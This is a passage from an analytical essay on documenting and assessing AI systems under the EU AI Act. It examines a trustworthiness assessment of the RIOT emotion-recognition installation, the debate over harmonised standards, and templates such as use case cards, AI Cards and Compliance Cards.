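Autischer and colleagues tested what a provider can achieve without harmonised standards. They applied a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which works as a long questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthy AI, to RIOT. This art installation uses a webcam to detect emotion in a viewer's face and changes the course of a film in response.

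The original software was no longer maintained, so the team rebuilt it. This baseline model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy. Despite this accuracy, testing showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was about 27%, close to the 25% expected from a blind guess among four emotions. The entropy of its predictions, calculated with the same formula as the Shannon index, was 1.38. The maximum for four categories is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the model was spreading its probability almost evenly over all four emotions.

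The training images also had no labels for age, gender or race, so the team could not check for bias. They used software to add these labels, brought in a third dataset and trained a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, although on a different set of images, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The team concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

The exercise clearly improved the software, and to answer the questions about fairness, the team had to find out who was in its data. The passing result is less trustworthy. The new model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy, which suggests it is now overconfident. Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 45.6% for those aged 70 or over. The team accepted this gap because it found no more training images of older people and because they were not the installation's main audience.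 It assessed two of the six aspects and, for lack of time, left out others with the same risk rating.

Autischer and colleagues state that their result does not amount to legal conformity. Under Article 43, a commercial provider of such a system could not have certified itself then, because there were no harmonised standards to apply.

### Whether standards are the right instrument

Much of the argument for standards is that the law is vague. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract and hard to implement. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. In the RIOT study, the minimum was 60%, and the people who built the model also decided whether it had passed. A common standard would let an outsider check such a decision without relying on the provider's own judgement. The JRC's 2023 review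 adds that standards put providers on an equal footing regardless of their size and resources.

Critics can reply that large companies find it easier to send experts to years of committee meetings, so the rules may suit them best. A deeper objection is that engineers in a private standards body have no special authority to decide questions of fairness, such as whether a system may be 22 points less accurate for older people. The Commission's assessment before citation offers some protection. A standard could avoid the question by requiring providers to measure and disclose such gaps without setting a limit, but its presumption of conformity would then cover systems with very different effects on people. IEEE 7000 has the same weakness.

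A single standard may also fit badly because high-risk systems vary so much. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), from a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, finds that general criteria for the information required by Article 13 are hard to derive, and proposes main categories of information instead. Datasheets and Model Cards already take a similar approach, using fixed headings and leaving readers to judge whether each answer is adequate.

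Standards can improve with use only if providers and authorities learn from actual assessments. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that such learning requires structured, comparable and traceable results. They find the present evidence fragmented.

For smaller companies, a common format for technical documentation may come from the European Commission instead. Under the amended Article 11 (Commission consolidated text, July 2026), the Commission must create a simplified form for small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Companies that choose simplified documentation must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

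## Use case cards: a template for recording what an AI system is for

*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) proposed a template for documenting an AI system's intended use. Most of the AI Act's requirements depend on a system's intended purpose, but a model card can describe the software thoroughly without specifying that purpose.

Hupont and her colleagues compared seven existing ways of documenting models and systems, including Model Cards and AI FactSheets, against a list of facts about use that they had drawn from drafts of the Act. None of the seven covered the type of product or whether the AI was a safety component, and five left out the area of application. Some covered intended use, but only in broad terms, and their examples lacked the detail needed to settle a legal question. The new template does well in this comparison, but this proves little because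 it was designed to record the facts on the list.

### Borrowing from software engineering

Software engineers have long written "use cases", short accounts of how somebody uses a program to reach a goal. Unified Modeling Language (UML), an established standard for drawing software systems, has symbols for them. Hupont and Gómez (2022), in *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language*, pointed out that a use case already contains much of what the Act calls intended purpose. They took a table that engineers commonly attach to UML diagrams, renamed four of its fields in legal terms and added a field for application areas.

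Hupont and her colleagues tried the template on a camera that takes a photo when people smile, a music recommender that predicts the listener's mood, and a driver monitoring system. They planned to apply it next to the 60 applications from the facial processing survey, as the start of a public catalogue.

The 2024 version added more fields but went back to the engineers' names for most of the old ones, and these don't always match the Act's terms. UML's "primary actor" is whoever starts the interaction, who may not be the Act's "deployer" (called the "user" in the drafts). If an office door opens when a worker smiles, the worker is the primary actor and the employer is the deployer. The card can list the employer among the stakeholders, but it has no field for the deployer.

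### The diagram and the table

Each card has a diagram and a table. In the diagram, a rectangle called the system boundary encloses the functions that the provider wants to document. Each function is an oval, also called a use case in UML. Ovals for functions that use AI are blue and the rest are white, a distinction that ordinary UML lacks. A system needs at least one blue oval to count as an AI system. Stick figures outside the rectangle represent actors, which are the people, groups, other software or devices that interact with the system.

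Lines show how these elements relate. A solid line joins an actor to a function. A dashed arrow marked "include" means one function contains another, and one marked "extend" means one function adds to another. A solid arrow between two actors means one is a special case of the other.

The table holds the written description:

| Field | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Conditions of normal use, in up to 100 words |
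| Scope | What the function delivers, in up to 100 words |
| Sustainable Development Goals | Any of the United Nations' 17 goals that the use advances |
| Type of product | One entry from a list |
| Safety component | Yes or no |
| Application areas | One or more entries from a list |
| Primary actor | Who starts the interaction |
| Stakeholders and interests | Other people involved or affected, and their interests |
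| Success end condition | The result when everything works |
| Failure protection | What the system does if it cannot reach the goal |
| Trigger | The action that starts the process |
| Main course | The steps in order |
| Extensions | What happens if a step goes differently |
| Open issues | Remaining concerns, including foreseeable misuses |

Type of product, safety component and application area are the main indicators of risk level. The product list has 18 types that EU product laws may cover, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, plus "other hardware" and "other software". A "yes" under safety component is a warning of high risk. The application area list has 19 high-risk uses from a draft of Annex III and 12 ordinary areas such as tourism and entertainment.

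These fields give only a first indication. For instance, none of them records whether the product needs an outside check, which the Act's product route requires. The lists are also out of date because they follow the Council's draft of December 2022. Under biometrics they include only remote identification, whereas the adopted Act also lists emotion recognition.

A more serious gap is that no field covers prohibited practices, which the 2022 template included in its list of areas. A provider whose software infers employees' emotions from their faces could choose an employment entry and conclude the system is high-risk, although the Act now bans it.

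### An app that describes a scene to blind users

Hupont and colleagues' main worked example is a phone app for people with visual impairments. The user wears goggles with a camera and presses a button on the right temple to take a picture. A synthetic voice then describes the scene: an office, four people, John on the left, a table and the exit door at the end of the room.

The person with the visual impairment is the primary actor. The other actors are surrounding persons, who may be strangers, and "familiar persons", such as relatives and caregivers, whose faces the user has registered in the app. In the diagram, familiar persons are a special case of surrounding persons.

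The central oval is "describe scene", which includes the AI functions for detecting objects and people, reading signs and producing speech. "Identify people" extends "detect people", because the app must find a face before it can identify the person. Taking the photo and registering a familiar person are white ovals. For clarity, the designers left out functions not directly linked to the narration, such as logging in. They needed only one table because they made "describe scene" the main use case and linked the other AI functions to it.

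The table lists the app as a software product. Under safety component, the answer is "no" because the app assists its user but does not fulfil a safety function. The table lists two application areas: social assistance, which is not high-risk, and remote biometric identification, which is. It includes the second because the app picks out familiar people by their faces. To recognise John, the app has to compare the faces in view, including those of strangers who have not agreed to this, with the registered ones. It therefore does more than phone unlocking, which only confirms a claimed identity.

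If the provider removes face recognition, the "identify people" oval disappears and registering familiar faces no longer has a purpose. The app can still report that four people are in the room, read a menu and locate the door. Social assistance is the only application area left, and the authors no longer consider the app high-risk.

The drawback of the change is that the user no longer learns that one of the four people is a friend. With a card, a provider can see this choice before anybody writes the code. The provider may instead be able to use the adopted Act's exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but the card has no field for the reasons the provider would need to give.

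Under open issues, the example states that the app is only for people with visual impairments, and that the provider keeps no copies of the pictures and will not use the information for marketing. A regulator would still have to check whether the provider keeps these promises.

### A camera that waits for smiles

After the photographer presses a button, the smiling camera takes the picture once every face it detects is smiling. Its application area is entertainment and leisure. However, a Beijing office installed a similar system that made workers smile before they could enter, print a document or change the temperature. Managers wanted to encourage a positive atmosphere, but some workers felt it manipulated their emotions.

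The scene app's risk comes from a function that its provider built and can remove, whereas the customer creates the camera's risk. The same diagram would apply whether the camera was used for a family photo or at the office printer. The card's only protection is the entry on misuse, which rules out monitoring or manipulating emotions at work. Hupont and Gómez argued in 2022 that this entry keeps the camera out of the high-risk category for managing workers.

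That is reasonable for a company that sells cameras to photographers. It would not help a company that advertised the same camera to offices, because sales material also counts towards the intended purpose. The entry also does not prevent a customer from misusing the camera.

The adopted Act's recitals distinguish between detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, and inferring an emotion from it. A door that only checks for a smile may therefore escape the ban on emotion recognition at work, while one that infers from the smile whether the worker is happy would fall under it. If the use case cards for both doors describe "smile detection", they could hide this difference.

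### How the designers tested the cards

Six people helped shape the template in a two-day workshop: two European Commission policy experts with a legal background, three Commission scientific officers, and an outside expert on UML and user experience. After a three-hour tutorial on UML, they all agreed that its use cases overlapped heavily with the information needed under the Act. They also found the table lacked the type of product, the application area and the safety component. One participant thought the cards would give companies "a hook to go through the AI Act".

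On the second day, they added these fields and one for the Sustainable Development Goals. The Act does not require the latter, but it could help authorities track beneficial uses. They then converted three existing examples and wrote two new cards. Hupont and colleagues treat this exercise as confirmation that the method is easy to use, but the evidence is weak because the people who found the cards easy had just designed them.

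The team next sent a questionnaire to 11 scientists who work on EU digital policy, seven of them computer scientists or engineers. Each scientist saw completed cards for three systems: the scene app, a driver monitoring system and software that detects cheating in exams.

| Question | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Fit with the context of the AI Act | 4.18 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.09 |
| Usefulness for judging the risk level | 3.82 |
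| Suitability of the learning curve | 3.55 |
| Importance of the diagram | 3.45 |
| Level of detail (3 means adequate) | 3.00 |

Five of the 11 respondents said that an important field was missing, and their suggestions included more explicit links to the AI Act and to other EU policies. The authors replied that most of the suggestions would fit under open issues and that future versions could consider these two links. Three respondents wanted to remove the product type, the Sustainable Development Goals or the diagram. The authors defended all three, arguing, for example, that a detailed classification needs both the product type and the application area.

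Some respondents could not tell the "AI system" from the "use cases" within it. The authors attributed this to unfamiliarity with UML, on which the group rated itself 2.36 out of 5. They expected providers to have little trouble, since their engineers commonly use UML, and added that the table matters more than the diagram.

This reply underrates the problem. The cards are also meant for regulators and the public, many of whom will not know UML. The confusion could lead to legal mistakes as well, because a single high-risk use case makes the whole system high-risk. A reader who takes one harmless oval for the entire system may miss a high-risk use case shown in another.

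The scores measure the 11 scientists' opinions of finished cards. Nobody asked them to fill in a card, or to work out a system's risk level and compare the answer with a lawyer's. With so few people, one respondent changing one rating by one point would shift an average by 0.09. Hupont and colleagues conclude that the cards have proved useful to providers as well as policymakers, but no providers took part. They promise a second validation with providers and users, and a searchable web registry of cards.

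Neither appears to have been published. The template and five examples are in a public code repository, but the idea has not become a standard. *LITMUS* (2026), a November paper on filling in risk cards automatically from documents, still describes a standardised card for use cases as something that would help.

### AI Cards: adding risks and a form that software can read

Hupont also worked on a broader template, AI Cards. Golpayegani and colleagues describe use case cards as the only documentation method until then designed specifically for the Act, but note that the cards leave out technical information and risk management. AI Cards adds both in a summary with nine sections: general information, intended use, components, data processing, human involvement, risks, quality, planned changes, and compliance with laws and standards.

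The section on intended use has separate entries for the deployer and the "AI subject", the person to whom the system's output applies. This solves the problem of the smiling door, because the employer and the worker would each have an entry. Another section records whether the people involved know about the AI and whether they can challenge, correct or reverse its output. The risk section summarises how likely and severe each kind of harm is, what measures the provider has taken and what risk remains.

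The example is Proctify, an imaginary exam monitoring tool. It analyses a student's head position and gaze through a webcam and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. The authors name several risks:

- The system may be less accurate for students with darker skin.
- It may raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses.
- It may make more errors, both false alarms and missed cases, for students whose health conditions or disabilities affect their facial behaviour.
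- Instructors may trust the alarms too much.

The provider's remedies for these problems are more diverse data, frequent accuracy tests, expert supervisors and clear rules for what to do after an alarm. A use case card could mention the problems under open issues, but it has no fields that link each risk to a remedy.

AI Cards also come in a machine-readable form, which stores facts as three-part statements such as "Proctify – has AI subject – student". A shared vocabulary fixes the meaning of the terms, so software can search many cards, compare them and apply legal rules to them. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) presents a tool that checks a system's domain, purpose, capability, deployer and subject against the high-risk uses in Annex III. The tool uses only what the provider enters, so a vague or misleading purpose will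 produce an unreliable result.

### Whether people find AI Cards usable

The first evaluation surveyed 23 master's students in data protection, law and AI, about 30% of whom held notable positions in public bodies, industry or non-governmental organisations. The students rated ten statements adapted from the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with scores from 0 to 100. The mean score was 66.30, a little below the 68 that researchers usually treat as average.

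The middling result reflects mixed answers to the individual questions. The students thought the parts of the framework fitted together well (4.22 out of 5), but tended to agree that people would need technical support to use it (3.35) and that they themselves would have a lot to learn first (3.30). Four of the 23 students saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public.

The second validation planned for AI Cards took place, unlike the one for use case cards. Golpayegani added responses from 18 academics and nine people from industry, policy and standards bodies, bringing the total to 50. In this larger group, 86% found the visual card useful or very useful for conveying key information. Their comments led to new entries for the source of the data, the legal basis for processing it, the hardware and the system's number in the EU database.

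This evidence is better than the evidence for use case cards, but only a small part of it comes from the nine outside practitioners. Golpayegani recruited the academics from the research centre that hosted the doctorate. The survey again collected opinions, so it does not show whether a provider can complete a card correctly or whether an inspector can rely on one.

### Are cards too simple?

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) criticises both templates for missing the complexity of a system's components and of the technical work from design to monitoring after sale. For example, a smile detector may depend on a purchased dataset, a model trained by another company and software that changes every month. An inspector could not work out from either card which version caused an error.

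The criticism is accurate, but it concerns a task the cards were not designed to do alone. Hupont and colleagues call the use case a small piece of the technical documentation and present their card as a preliminary tool. AI Cards names a system's main components and links to their separate documentation. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who would give an inspector a card instead of the full file that Annex IV requires.

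Lucaj and colleagues propose an alternative with separate templates for data, models and applications, and a record of every version. They interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers. Seven had the opposite complaint, fearing that such comprehensive templates would overwhelm somebody working on a single task. One interviewee also objected that developers cannot easily predict inappropriate uses. That objection applies equally to use case cards, since the smiling camera's low-risk classification depends on an entry about misuse.

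Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance Cards*, tried to automate the check of whether an AI system complies with the Act. The provider fills in a card for the overall project, and the suppliers of datasets and models fill in cards for their own parts. A program of if-then rules reads all the cards and predicts whether the combination complies. If the provider of a high-risk system replaced a dataset, the program could repeat the check at once. The Commission had estimated that a manual review of documents for some products would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500.

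Compliance Cards go further than the other two templates because they assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements as well as describing it, which also makes their mistakes more dangerous. Many of the requirements call for judgement, such as whether accuracy is "appropriate", and a yes-or-no entry hides the reasoning. Marino and colleagues left evaluating the accuracy, speed and cost of Compliance Cards to future work. Their program also has to be told early on whether an AI system is high-risk, the question that use case cards address.

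Use case cards still lack the kind of tests that Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) report in *PASTA*. Their tool uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five laws and bills, including the AI Act. Twelve practitioners completed the description themselves, taking 28 minutes on average. In a separate test, the tool's scores for violations correlated with experts' scores at 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This moderate agreement is enough to help a developer find likely problems, but not to replace a legal review.
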